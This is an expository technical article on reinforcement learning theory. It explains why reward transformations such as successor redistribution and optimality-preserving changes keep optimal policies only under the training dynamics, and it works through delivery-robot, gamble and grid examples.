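# Reward transformations that preserve optimal policies only under fixed transition dynamics

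## Rewards, dynamics, and what it means for two rewards to be equivalent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in an environment over many steps, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Different reward functions often lead to the same optimal policy, and researchers then treat them as equivalent. But the optimal policy also depends on the transition dynamics, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. Some changes to a reward therefore preserve the optimal policy under one set of dynamics and alter it under another. This matters whenever someone learns a reward in a training environment and reuses it in a new environment.

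### A delivery robot

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. A robot with one parcel to deliver illustrates all its parts. The five states are the depot, a yard, the customer's door, a ditch, and "job cancelled". At the depot, the robot has three actions. It can take the icy street, which leads to the customer's door with probability 0.8 and the ditch with probability 0.2. It can take the tunnel, which always leads to the yard, where every action leads to the customer's door. Or it can decline the job, which leads to "job cancelled". The customer's door, the ditch, and "job cancelled" are terminal states, where nothing further happens and no reward follows. The probabilities of reaching each next state, given the current state and action, are the transition dynamics, written τ.

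The reward R(s,a,s') depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s'. In this example, a delivery by either route gives a reward of 10, a slide into the ditch gives −10, and every other step gives 0. A discount γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. We use γ = 0.9.

A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards, and its Q-function is the same sum when the first action is a:

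Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV(S')], with S' drawn from τ(s,a).

An asterisk marks the versions in which the agent acts as well as possible from then on. From the yard the robot is certain to receive 10, so Q*(depot, tunnel) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The street gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and declining gives 0. The optimal advantage A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) measures how much worse an action is than the best one in that state. At the depot it is 0 for the tunnel, −3 for the street and −9 for declining. An action with advantage zero is optimal, and a policy is optimal if it uses only optimal actions in every state. Ties are common, so the theory compares sets of optimal policies. In the yard, for example, all three actions are equally good, so the robot has infinitely many optimal policies, all of which take the tunnel at the depot.

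### Learning a reward, and why data run out

An engineer can write down the reward for a parcel robot. For many real tasks, though, nobody knows how to write a reward that reliably produces the intended behaviour, so people try to learn one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, either to teach a machine from an expert's example or to find out what a natural system is optimising. Another method learns the reward from people's judgements about which of two stretches of behaviour is better.

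Sometimes a learned reward is needed only for imitation. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) have the more demanding aim of recovering the rewards people actually face. They trace this aim to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which held that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so predicting behaviour in new circumstances requires those rewards and not just a pattern that fits old behaviour.

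Suppose an observer watches the robot take the tunnel ten million times. A reward of zero everywhere fits these observations, since it makes every action optimal. We can rule it out by assuming that the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time, so any action never observed must be worse. Many other rewards still fit. If the ditch carries no penalty, the street is worth 8, which is still less than the tunnel's 9. If the penalty is 50, the street is worth −2. The tunnel is optimal in both cases, so watching more deliveries would not distinguish these rewards from the original.

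A demonstrator who makes mistakes turns out to be more informative, provided that costly mistakes are rarer. Say the robot picks each action with probability proportional to e^A*. It then takes the street about 5% of the time if the ditch costs 10, and about 27% of the time if the ditch is free, so the frequencies reveal the size of the advantage. But they don't reveal everything. Cao and colleagues study a close relative, the soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy), so that better actions are more likely but none has probability zero. Take such a policy π, a bonus of weight λ, and any function v of the state whatever. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward of the form R(s,a) produces π with v as its value function:

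R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s'|s,a) v(s'), summing over s'.

Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so knowing the policy exactly gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

None of this need matter. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same decisions, any of them will do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the thought into an exact condition. Treat the source of data as a function f, where f(R) is what an observer with unlimited data would see if R were the true reward. Rewards with the same f(R) form a class, and a learning algorithm that fits the data may end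 up at any member of the class that contains the true one. Now treat the intended use as a second function g; for instance, g(R) could be the set of optimal policies in some environment. This too sorts rewards into classes, and within each class the rewards are interchangeable for that use. The data suffice for the use exactly when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

in other words when every class of the data source fits inside a single class of the use.

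If two rewards have the same Q-function, they also agree on anything computed from it, including every policy derived from it. Later steps of the calculation therefore cannot remove ambiguity introduced earlier. The framework assumes unlimited data and a demonstrator who exactly matches the learning algorithm's model of behaviour. Real demonstrators rarely do, so the framework's positive results are best read as upper bounds on what a method could achieve.

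For the robot, let f(R) be the set of optimal actions in each state of the training environment. Reward functions that assign −10, 0 and −50 to the ditch are then in the same equivalence class. The table gives the value of the two options worth considering at the depot under each reward function, first in the training environment and then after one change to it.

| Reward for the ditch | Street succeeds 80%, γ = 0.9 | Street succeeds 92%, γ = 0.9 | Street succeeds 80%, γ = 0.7 |
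|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | street 6, tunnel 9 | street 8.4, tunnel 9 | street 6, tunnel 7 |
| 0 | street 8, tunnel 9 | street 9.2, tunnel 9 | street 8, tunnel 7 |
| −50 | street −2, tunnel 9 | street 5.2, tunnel 9 | street −2, tunnel 7 |

The data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the training environment. If someone then grits the street, the robot gets through 92% of the time, and the reward with a free ditch makes the street the best choice while the other two still favour the tunnel. Setting γ = 0.7 on the old ice splits the three rewards in the same way. The claim that "these rewards have the same optimal policies" is therefore incomplete without a τ and a γ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) writes both as subscripts on the equivalence relation, and the guarantees in its positive results cover the dynamics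 and discount used in training.

### Scaling and shaping

Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant c > 0. This multiplies every policy's value by c, so it doesn't change how policies rank against each other, whatever the dynamics or the discount.

The other is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a way to guide a learning agent with extra rewards. Choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, with Φ = 0 at terminal states, and replace R(s,a,s') by

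R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

To see why this preserves optimal policies, add up the extra terms along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with each step discounted:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), summing over t = 0, …, n − 1,

which tends to −Φ(s₀) as n grows.

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, and the last term goes to zero because γ is below 1. The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, which no action can influence. In any state s, the value and all Q-values fall by Φ(s), so the advantages do not change. This holds for every path regardless of its probability, so the result does not depend on τ.

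Potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies only if the shaping term uses the same γ as the evaluation. Suppose the yard has a potential of −10, every other state has a potential of zero, and γ = 0.9. Entering the yard now gives a reward of −9 and the delivery from there gives 20, so the tunnel is worth −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9, as before. If the same shaped reward is evaluated with γ = 0.7, the tunnel is worth 5 instead of the 7 it has under the unshaped reward, so the street, worth 6, becomes the better route.

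Bonuses that do not come from a potential can make bad behaviour optimal even in the environment they were designed for. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates this with a bicycle that receives a reward of −1 for every move and 100 at the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward followed by a move back earns a total of 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. A potential-based bonus would subtract the 3 again on the backward move, and the two moves would total −2, as they did without the bonus. This has happened in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent they had rewarded for cycling towards a goal, but not penalised for cycling away, rode in circles around its starting point.

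### Same best policies, different ranking

Agreement on the optimal policies is a fairly weak kind of equivalence. A stronger kind is agreement on the whole policy order, the ranking of all policies by expected return. The tunnel is the robot's best option with the ditch at −10 or at −50, but the full ranking changes from tunnel, street, decline at −10 to tunnel, decline, street at −50.

The order of policies includes those that randomise, which makes it more sensitive to the reward than a ranking of the three actions. A robot that takes the tunnel 80% of the time and otherwise declines gets an average reward of 7.2. That is better than always taking the street if the ditch carries a penalty of 10, because the street then averages 6, but worse if the ditch carries no penalty, because the street then averages 8. So these two rewards also order policies differently, although they rank the three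 actions the same way.

Rewards with the same policy order always have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that the reverse fails in every environment except the smallest, with one state and two actions. This matters in practice because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum. If the robot never discovers the tunnel, its behavior depends on how the reward ranks the street against declining, and the −10 and −50 versions rank these two options differently. Scaling and shaping also preserve the policy order, because scaling multiplies every policy's expected return by the same positive constant and shaping shifts them all by the same amount.

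### What the reward may depend on

Many authors write rewards as R(s,a), or as R(s) alone, and for a single environment the choice hardly matters. Averaging R(s,a,s') over the successor states gives R(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S')], and every policy keeps its value. But the average depends on the dynamics. The reward with the free ditch averages to 8 on the icy street, and storing that 8 as R(depot, street) loses nothing while the street stays icy. After the gritting, the street is worth 9.2 under the original reward and is the best choice, but the stored number is still 8, so the tunnel still ranks first. Skalse and Abate keep the successor state in their rewards because they compare environments with different τ.

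One could instead assume that the true reward has the form R(s,a). This removes a good deal of ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues note that the Q-function then determines the reward uniquely, because reward can no longer be shifted between successor states. But this assumes that the demonstrator's reward for an action doesn't depend on which state follows. That seems hard to defend for a robot on ice, unless the modeller adds states to represent the missing information.

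Restricting rewards to the form R(s, a) does not remove the dependence on dynamics either. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, the free part of the reward is v(s) − γ Σ τ(s'|s,a) v(s'), which is potential shaping (with Φ = −v) averaged over the successor states of the training environment. Under a different τ, the terms no longer cancel along a path, so an ambiguity that seemed harmless can affect which action is best. Rewards of the form R(s) leave even less freedom, but usually some. Without terminal states, a constant potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every reward, which all three forms allow.

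Three wider families of change depend more directly on the dynamics. Successor redistribution moves reward among an action's possible successor states without changing the expected reward under τ. Optimality-preserving transformations include every change that, for a given τ and γ, leaves the set of optimal actions in each state the same, as changing the reward for the ditch did on the icy street. Zero-preserving monotone transformations keep the ranking of single-step rewards and keep zero at zero, which is generally not enough to preserve the optimal policies when outcomes are uncertain.

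## Redistributing reward across successor states

The icy street is worth 6 to the delivery robot because the robot reaches the customer's door with probability 0.8, for a reward of 10, and ends up in the ditch with probability 0.2, for a reward of −10. The street is also worth 6 if the rewards are 7.5 at the door and 0 in the ditch, or 5 at the door and 10 in the ditch. In the last case, the robot gets a larger reward for crashing than for delivering. Yet as long as the ice stays the same, every choice at the depot is worth what it was before.

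This is successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced under the name S'-redistribution. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by it under dynamics τ₁ if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s,a,S')] = E[R₂(s,a,S')], with S' drawn from τ₁(s,a).

The condition applies to each state and action separately, so reward can move between the outcomes of one action but not from one action to another. How much each outcome's reward can change depends on the outcomes' relative probabilities. Because the door is four times as likely as the ditch, lowering the door's reward by 1 allows the ditch's reward to rise by 4. Removing the ditch's penalty without changing the door's reward violates the condition, because it raises the street's average reward from 6 to 8.

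Many reward functions satisfy this condition. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries, and the condition fixes only 400 averages, one for each state-action pair.

### Why the Q-function stays the same

Skalse and colleagues prove that successor redistribution leaves every Q-function unchanged, and that no other change to the reward does. The proof uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values of the actions that follow it. For any policy π,

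Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γQ(S',A')],

where S' comes from τ₁(s,a) and A' is the action that π takes in S'. Moving the reward to one side gives

E[R(s,a,S')] = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(S',A')].

If two rewards have the same Q-function, the right-hand side is the same for both. Their expected rewards are therefore equal for every state and action, which is the definition of successor redistribution.

Suppose instead that the expected rewards are equal, and call the two Q-functions Q₁ and Q₂. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the rewards, so the difference D = Q₁ − Q₂ satisfies D(s,a) = γE[D(S',A')]. The absolute value of an average is at most the largest absolute value being averaged, so the largest value of |D| is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, that value must be zero, and the Q-functions are identical.

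The argument holds for any policy, including an optimal one, so it applies to Q*. It also applies to the soft-optimal agent, whose Bellman equation replaces Q(S',A') with λ log Σ exp(Q(S',a')/λ), summed over the actions a'. That term depends on the reward only through Q, so the same rearrangement is valid.

Since no Q-function changes, no policy's expected return changes. Two rewards that differ by successor redistribution therefore rank all policies the same way in the training environment, not just the optimal ones. Comparing average scores there can't distinguish the two rewards, however many policies we try. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards give the same policy order exactly when they differ by some combination of successor redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling. Of these three, only successor redistribution is defined in terms of τ.

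### Why behaviour cannot reveal it

A demonstrator chooses an action before knowing its outcome. The robot takes the street without knowing whether it will slide, so its choice can reflect the street's average reward but not how that average divides between the door and the ditch. An observer who also records where the robot ends up learns how slippery the ice is, which is information about τ, not R.

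The theorem makes this precise for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies, the usual models of behaviour, because each is computed from a Q-function. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βA*), where a larger β means fewer mistakes.

The frequencies of a demonstrator's mistakes do not help here, because the advantages they reveal are differences between averages. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies each determine the reward only up to successor redistribution and potential shaping. In the world with 100 states and 4 actions, unlimited data from such a demonstrator would determine 300 of the reward function's 40,000 dimensions. Of the undetermined dimensions, 100 are due to potential shaping and 39,600 to successor redistribution.

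### A gamble with two outcomes

The smallest example has a single decision between two actions. Action a leads to state g or state h with probability 0.5 each, and action b gives a certain reward of 0.5. All outcomes are terminal. The true reward for a is 2 at g and 0 at h, but the learner has inferred 0 at g and 2 at h.

Under either reward, a is worth 1 and b is worth 0.5. An optimal demonstrator therefore always takes a, and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1 takes a about 62% of the time. Because behavior is the same under both rewards, more demonstrations from the same dynamics would not help the learner tell which reward the demonstrator has.

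If the probability of g now rises to 0.9, the true value of action a rises to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but its value under the learned reward is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The agent therefore switches from a to b even though a has become more valuable, and it receives 0.5, a loss of 1.3 compared with choosing a.

| Probability of g | True worth of a | Worth of a under the learned reward | Agent's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
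| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | a | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | a | 0 |
| 0.5 (training) | 1 | 1 | a | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | a | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | b | 1.3 |

Between 0.25 and 0.75, the learned reward ranks the two actions correctly even though it ranks the outcomes in reverse. An engineer who tested it at 0.7 would see the correct action chosen and might conclude that the reward transfers.

The mirror image is also just one of infinitely many rewards that fit. Any reward of x at g and 2 − x at h gives a the same worth in training. If g has probability p in the new environment, a is then worth

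1 + (2p − 1)(x − 1).

At p = 0.9, the agent still chooses correctly for every x above 0.375, so many of the rewards that fit the training data are harmless here. But the other rewards fit the data equally well. For any p other than 0.5, we can give action a any expected reward by choosing x. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's dynamics differ at all between the training environment and a new one, a reward that fits the training data can give that action any expected reward in the new environment.

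### What judgements of outcomes add

The two rewards for the gamble have the same average but differ on every play. Seeing the reward for one play that ended at g is enough to distinguish them, because it is 2 under one and 0 under the other. A person's judgment of which of two plays went better can also distinguish them.

Skalse and colleagues analyse such judgements with a standard model of a fallible judge. When the judge compares two stretches of behaviour with returns G₁ and G₂, the probability of preferring the second is

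e^(βG₂) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)).

Let the first stretch be empty, with a return of zero, and let the second be a single step. If P is the probability that the judge prefers the step, then R(s,a,s') = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)). With β = 1, a judge with the true reward would prefer landing at g to the empty stretch about 88% of the time, and a judge with the mirror-image reward would do so 50% of the time. These frequencies determine the reward of each possible step, so redistributing reward among outcomes that can occur would change them. Comparisons of complete runs from the starting state determine the reward slightly less fully, because certain forms of potential shaping shift the return of every run equally, but these comparisons can also detect successor redistribution among outcomes that can occur.

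Q-values, by contrast, change under potential shaping but not under successor redistribution. Skalse and colleagues show that when each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. Someone who plans to reuse a reward under new dynamics therefore has a reason to collect judgements of outcomes, even if demonstrations are enough for the training environment.

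All this assumes the judge scores what happened. But many people would call a sensible gamble the right decision even when it turned out badly. A judge who scored decisions this way would be reporting something like Q-values, which would again hide the split between g and h.

### Slippery ground and firm ground

In the gamble, the value of one action changes, but Skalse and Abate give an example in which the entire ranking of policies reverses. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. In the training environment, the ground is slippery. Going right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. In the new environment, the ground is firm and every move takes the agent where it intends to go.

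The reward depends only on how the agent's position changes. The following pair of rewards has the properties that Skalse and Abate describe.

| Change of position | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, going right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under R₁ and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under R₂. Going left earns −1 under both. Going up or down earns (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0 under R₁ and (0 − 2 + 2)/3 = 0 under R₂. The averages match in every cell, so the two rewards differ by successor redistribution. The best policy under either reward is to go right forever, which is worth 10 with γ = 0.9.

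On firm ground the diagonal moves no longer occur. Going right still earns 1 under R₁, but under R₂ it now earns −1 and going left earns 1. If R₁ is the true reward and the agent has learned R₂, it goes left forever and collects −10 instead of 10. No policy does worse, because R₂ equals −R₁ for every move possible on firm ground.

The new environment is an ordinary one in which the agent has better control over its movements than it had in training. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) contains the same example and describes a more general way to produce such conflicts. Reward is redistributed under the training dynamics so that, in the new environment, one reward function mainly favours taking a particular action in a particular state as often as possible, and the other mainly favours taking it as rarely as possible.

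Requiring one uniform rule for the whole grid does not exclude R₂, because R₂ treats all cells alike and ignores which action the agent took. R₁ is simpler, though, since it gives the same reward for every kind of rightward move. Skalse and Abate discuss using simplicity to address this problem. If the true reward is probably simple and the learner looks for simple rewards, the learned reward will probably be close to the true one, provided that the data can distinguish the simple rewards from each other. On the slippery grid, whether the data can do so depends on whether R₂ counts as simple. Either way, the protection comes from an assumption about the reward rather than from the demonstrations.

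### Transitions that never happen in training

Successor redistribution can change the rewards of rare outcomes the most, because a large change in their reward barely moves the average. Suppose an action leads to an accident with probability 0.001. A reward of 10 for the ordinary outcome and 0 for the accident averages 9.99, as does a reward of about 11 for the ordinary outcome and −1,000 for the accident. Behaviour in training is therefore the same whether the accident is harmless or catastrophic. If the probability of an accident rises to 5%, the action is worth 9.5 under the first reward and about −39.5 under the second.

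An outcome with zero probability doesn't affect the expected reward, so its reward can be anything. Successor redistribution therefore includes any change to the rewards of impossible transitions, which usually make up most of a reward function's entries. On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, each action can reach only 3 of the 100 cells, so 97% of the entries are for transitions that never occur.

If the training dynamics are deterministic, redistribution across successor states can change only the rewards for transitions that never occur, because each action has one outcome and its average reward is the reward for that outcome. A learner trained on firm ground can therefore learn the rewards for straight moves without learning anything about diagonal ones. On slippery ground, two thirds of moves are diagonal. A reward that matches R₁ on straight moves but gives −5 for each rightward diagonal and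 5 for each leftward one would average −3 for going right and 3 for going left.

Less strange values can also lead to a bad policy. In the delivery robot's training environment, the tunnel always leads to the yard. Suppose the tunnel wall later collapses, and 30% of trips through it now end in the ditch. With the true penalty of −10, the tunnel is worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 10 = 3.3, so the robot should take the street, which is worth 6. But the training data did not constrain the reward for going from the tunnel into the ditch. If the learner started every reward at zero and adjusted only those that the data affected, this one is still zero. The tunnel then appears to be worth 6.3, so the robot takes it and earns 2.7 less on average than it would by taking the street.

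A learner could avoid this particular mistake by assuming that the ditch gives the same reward however the robot enters it. The assumption is reasonable, but it reuses the ditch's reward from the street, where behaviour determines only an average of the rewards for the door and the ditch. A learner that had assigned a reward of 5 to the door and 10 to the ditch would then treat the collapsed tunnel as an improvement.

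Judgements of outcomes do not solve the problem either if they cover only what can happen in training. None of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues analyse, including demonstrations, returns and comparisons, determines the rewards of impossible transitions. Data from complete runs also leave open the rewards of transitions that are possible but start from a state the agent can never reach. To settle these rewards, someone would have to judge descriptions or simulations of events that the training environment cannot produce. Without such data, the learned reward for these transitions depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference among rewards that fit equally well.

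### Rewards that ignore the successor state

If the reward cannot depend on s', successor redistribution is impossible, because two rewards of the form r(s,a) with the same expectations are the same reward. Skalse and Abate's impossibility result for changed dynamics relies on successor redistribution, and they note that it does not apply when both the true and learned rewards have this form.

Both halves of that condition matter, because the restriction gives the learner a unique answer whether or not it is right. In the gamble, a restricted learner finds r = 1 for action a, which, like the 8 stored for the icy street, goes out of date when the odds change. The agent still picks a, which happens to be correct when g has probability 0.9 but loses 0.3 when g has probability 0.1. On the slippery grid, a restricted learner finds 1 for going right and −1 for going left, so it goes right on firm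 ground, which is the best policy if R₁ is the true reward and the worst if R₂ is.

The restriction is justified when the reward comes from the action itself, as with a toll, the fuel for a trip, or a fee that the agent receives regardless of the result, but not when the agent cares about an outcome that depends partly on chance.

Skalse and colleagues point out that adding auxiliary states turns the second case into the first. In the gamble, we can let the agent spend one step in g or h and collect its reward on leaving. The reward is 2/γ for leaving g, which discounting reduces to 2, and 0 for leaving h. The reward then no longer depends on the successor state, so the Q-values for all states, including g and h, determine it uniquely.

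Demonstrations still do not reveal what g and h each pay, because the agent has nothing to decide at either state. We can swap the two payments without changing the value of a at the start, and the swap causes the same loss of 1.3 when the probability of g rises to 0.9. Successor redistribution is no longer available, but potential shaping, averaged over the training dynamics, has the same effect. We set Φ to 2/γ at g, −2/γ at h and zero everywhere else. The reward for a at the start does not change, because the two potentials cancel on average when g and h are equally likely, as they are in training. Leaving g now pays 2/γ − 2/γ = 0, and leaving h pays 2/γ.

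Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards of the form r(s,a) and reach a similarly strict conclusion. They consider demonstrators who maximise reward plus a bonus such as entropy, possibly subject to safety limits. The rewards that fit the behaviour all give the same policy under every small change in the dynamics and every setting of the safety limits only if the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The behaviour never determines the reward this precisely when there is more than one state and r(s,a) is not restricted further.

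Even R(s,a,s') can leave out something that matters. Suppose the customer pays 12 for an intact parcel and charges 8 for a broken one, and one parcel in ten breaks. If the state records only that the robot is at the door, the learner sees an average reward of 10. A rougher road that breaks half the parcels lowers the average to 2, although the robot still reaches the same door by the same street. Skalse and colleagues treat this reward as random even when s, a and s' are known, and observe that it creates an ambiguity much like successor redistribution, with the average taken over the possible payments. Allowing the reward to depend on s' therefore helps only if s' includes whatever affects the reward and might change in frequency.

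## Changing the rewards while keeping the same actions best

Successor redistribution leaves the average reward of every action as it was. Many other changes alter those averages without changing which action is best, as a larger penalty for the ditch did in the delivery example. Skalse and colleagues define these optimality-preserving transformations with a function Ψ that assigns a number to each state. A reward R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation, under dynamics τ₁ and discount γ, if some Ψ satisfies

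E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s), with S' drawn from τ₁(s,a),

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁.

This definition uses the old reward R₁ only to determine which actions are optimal. It does not depend on how much those actions earned or how much worse the others were.

### Why Ψ is the new value function

Every state has at least one optimal action, and for that action the two sides are equal. The largest left-hand side over all actions is therefore Ψ(s) itself:

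Ψ(s) = max over a of E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')].

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that acts optimally under R₂. When γ is below 1, its only solution is the optimal value function V₂*, so Ψ = V₂*. The left-hand side of the definition is then Q₂*(s,a), and the condition becomes Q₂*(s,a) ≤ V₂*(s), with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R₁. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal actions. Conversely, if R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁, then V₂* satisfies the condition and can serve as Ψ. So these transformations are exactly the ones that preserve the set of optimal policies, which is what Skalse and colleagues set out to prove.

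The theorem also shows how little an optimal demonstrator reveals about the reward. In the world with 100 states and 4 actions, a perfect demonstrator with a single best action in each state determines none of the 300 reward dimensions that a demonstrator who makes informative mistakes would determine. The observer gets only 300 inequalities, each showing that one action is worse than the best action in that state by some unknown amount.

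Even that assumes the demonstrator uses every optimal action some of the time. Suppose two routes are equally good and the demonstrator takes the same one every day out of habit. The learner concludes that the other route is worse. Skalse and colleagues consider this error mild when the reward is used to compute a policy, because it can't make a bad action look optimal. That holds as long as the dynamics stay the same. If the habitual route later closes, the learned reward still penalizes the other one, and the penalty could be large enough to send the agent down a third route that is worse than both.

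An observer who sees only complete runs learns even less, because the runs show the optimal actions only in states the demonstrator visits. In all other states, the learned reward may favour any action, provided it doesn't make going there attractive. If new dynamics carry the agent into one of those states, it follows a reward that the data don't support.

### A recipe

The definition can be turned around to generate rewards. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, with zero at terminal states. Choose a shortfall δ(s,a) for each action, zero if the action is optimal and any positive number if it is not. Then set

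R₂(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')] − δ(s,a), with S' drawn from τ₁(s,a).

Every reward of the form R(s,a) that keeps the same actions optimal comes from some choice of Ψ and δ, and successor redistribution gives the rewards that also depend on s'. For the robot's original reward, Ψ is 9 at the depot and 10 in the yard, and δ is 0 for the tunnel, 3 for the street and 9 for declining the job. Changing the ditch's reward affects only the street's δ, which falls to 1 if the ditch's reward changes from −10 to 0 and rises to 11 if it changes to −50.

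The formula depends on the training dynamics τ₁ in two ways. The expectation averages Ψ over successor states under τ₁, and the actions with δ = 0 are the ones that were best under τ₁, which may not be best under other dynamics.

To see what happens under new dynamics τ₂, add γΨ(s') − Ψ(s) to R₂. This is potential shaping, so it doesn't affect the optimal policy under any dynamics. Averaged over τ₂, the result is

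−δ(s,a) + γ(E₂[Ψ(S')] − E₁[Ψ(S')]),

where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the old and new dynamics. The agent behaves as if this were its reward. The first term pulls it towards the old optimal actions. Its whole response to the new dynamics is in the second term, which depends on Ψ, and the training data did not constrain Ψ.

In the collapsed tunnel from the previous section, 30% of trips end in the ditch. The street's entry stays at −3, and the tunnel's becomes −0.27 × Ψ(yard). With Ψ(yard) = 10, the tunnel's entry is −2.7 and the robot keeps using the tunnel. With Ψ(yard) = 20, it is −5.4 and the robot switches to the street. With Ψ(yard) = −10, it is 2.7, so the collapse makes the tunnel more attractive. All three rewards fit the training environment perfectly. The street is the better route after the collapse, but only the second reward makes the robot choose it, and it does so by accident.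 The yard's true value is 10, but the robot still chooses the tunnel with that value because a reward stored by action has no entry for landing in the ditch.

### Keeping a bonus harmless during training

Engineers who add a bonus to a reward want it to be optimality-preserving too. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that an agent hardly ever finds any by chance, and developers therefore give it extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent may then chase the bonus instead of the points. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, correct the bonus at every step with the agent's own value estimates. The agent keeps one set of estimates for the game's reward (E) and another for the bonus (I), both for its current policy, and the method computes

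C = V_E(s) − Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s').

A bonus of exactly C would make the action as good in total as the policy's average in that state. If the action is worse than average by the game's own reward, the method cuts any larger bonus to just below C, so the action stays worse than average in total. If the action is at least as good as average, the method raises any smaller bonus to C.

Suppose the robot already takes the tunnel, worth 9, and someone adds a bonus of 5 for trying the street, worth 6. If there are no other bonuses, C is 3, so the method cuts the 5 to just under 3. In the recipe's terms, the bonus may shrink the street's δ but not remove it. Potential shaping, by contrast, leaves every δ unchanged. Forbes and colleagues prove that their method permits harmless bonuses that no potential can produce, such as a bonus equal to the game's own reward.

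Their guarantee is that the agent ends up with a policy that is optimal for the game's own reward. It assumes accurate values and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when changing one action in one state would give a strictly preferable one. It also assumes the dynamics of the training environment, because every expectation in the proof and the values that determine C depend on that environment's transitions. If the street is gritted and its value rises to 8.4, C falls to 0.6. An agent that re-estimates its values will shrink the bonus to match. But a stored bonus of just under 3 lifts the street to about 11.4, above the tunnel's 9, and the robot takes the wrong route. The method can therefore adapt to a change in dynamics only if the bonuses are recomputed.

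Forbes and colleagues tested the method only in the unmodified game. A version that phases in the correction scored higher than the uncorrected bonus, with 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). An older method based on potentials adds bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all at the last step. With a discount of 0.99 and up to 4,500 steps, that final deduction can reach about 10¹⁹. The agent trained with this older method learned to stand still and never scored a point, though each variant was run only once.

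### The advantage used as a reward

Setting Ψ = 0 removes the expectation from the recipe and leaves R₂(s,a) = −δ(s,a). The best actions then get reward 0, and all others get a negative reward. If δ is the true shortfall, R₂ is the optimal advantage A*.

Rewards of this kind are never above zero, so no policy can have a value above zero under any dynamics. Every state has an action with reward 0, so a policy that always takes such actions has a value of exactly zero.

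The optimal value is therefore zero in every state, under any dynamics and any discount. So Q*(s,a) equals R₂(s,a), and the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, which was also the best action in the training environment. R₂ is not ideal for transfer, even though its optimal policy never depends on the dynamics, because it makes the old policy optimal everywhere.

A driver can cross a bridge, worth 9, or take a road, worth 7. The advantages are 0 and −2, and a learner stores these as its rewards. In a new environment, the bridge fails half the time, and a failure is worth −20. Crossing is now worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.5, while the road is still worth 7. The learned rewards are still 0 and −2, so the learner chooses the bridge and gets 12.5 less on average than it would by taking the road. More planning doesn't help, because the learned rewards don't account for the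 collapse.

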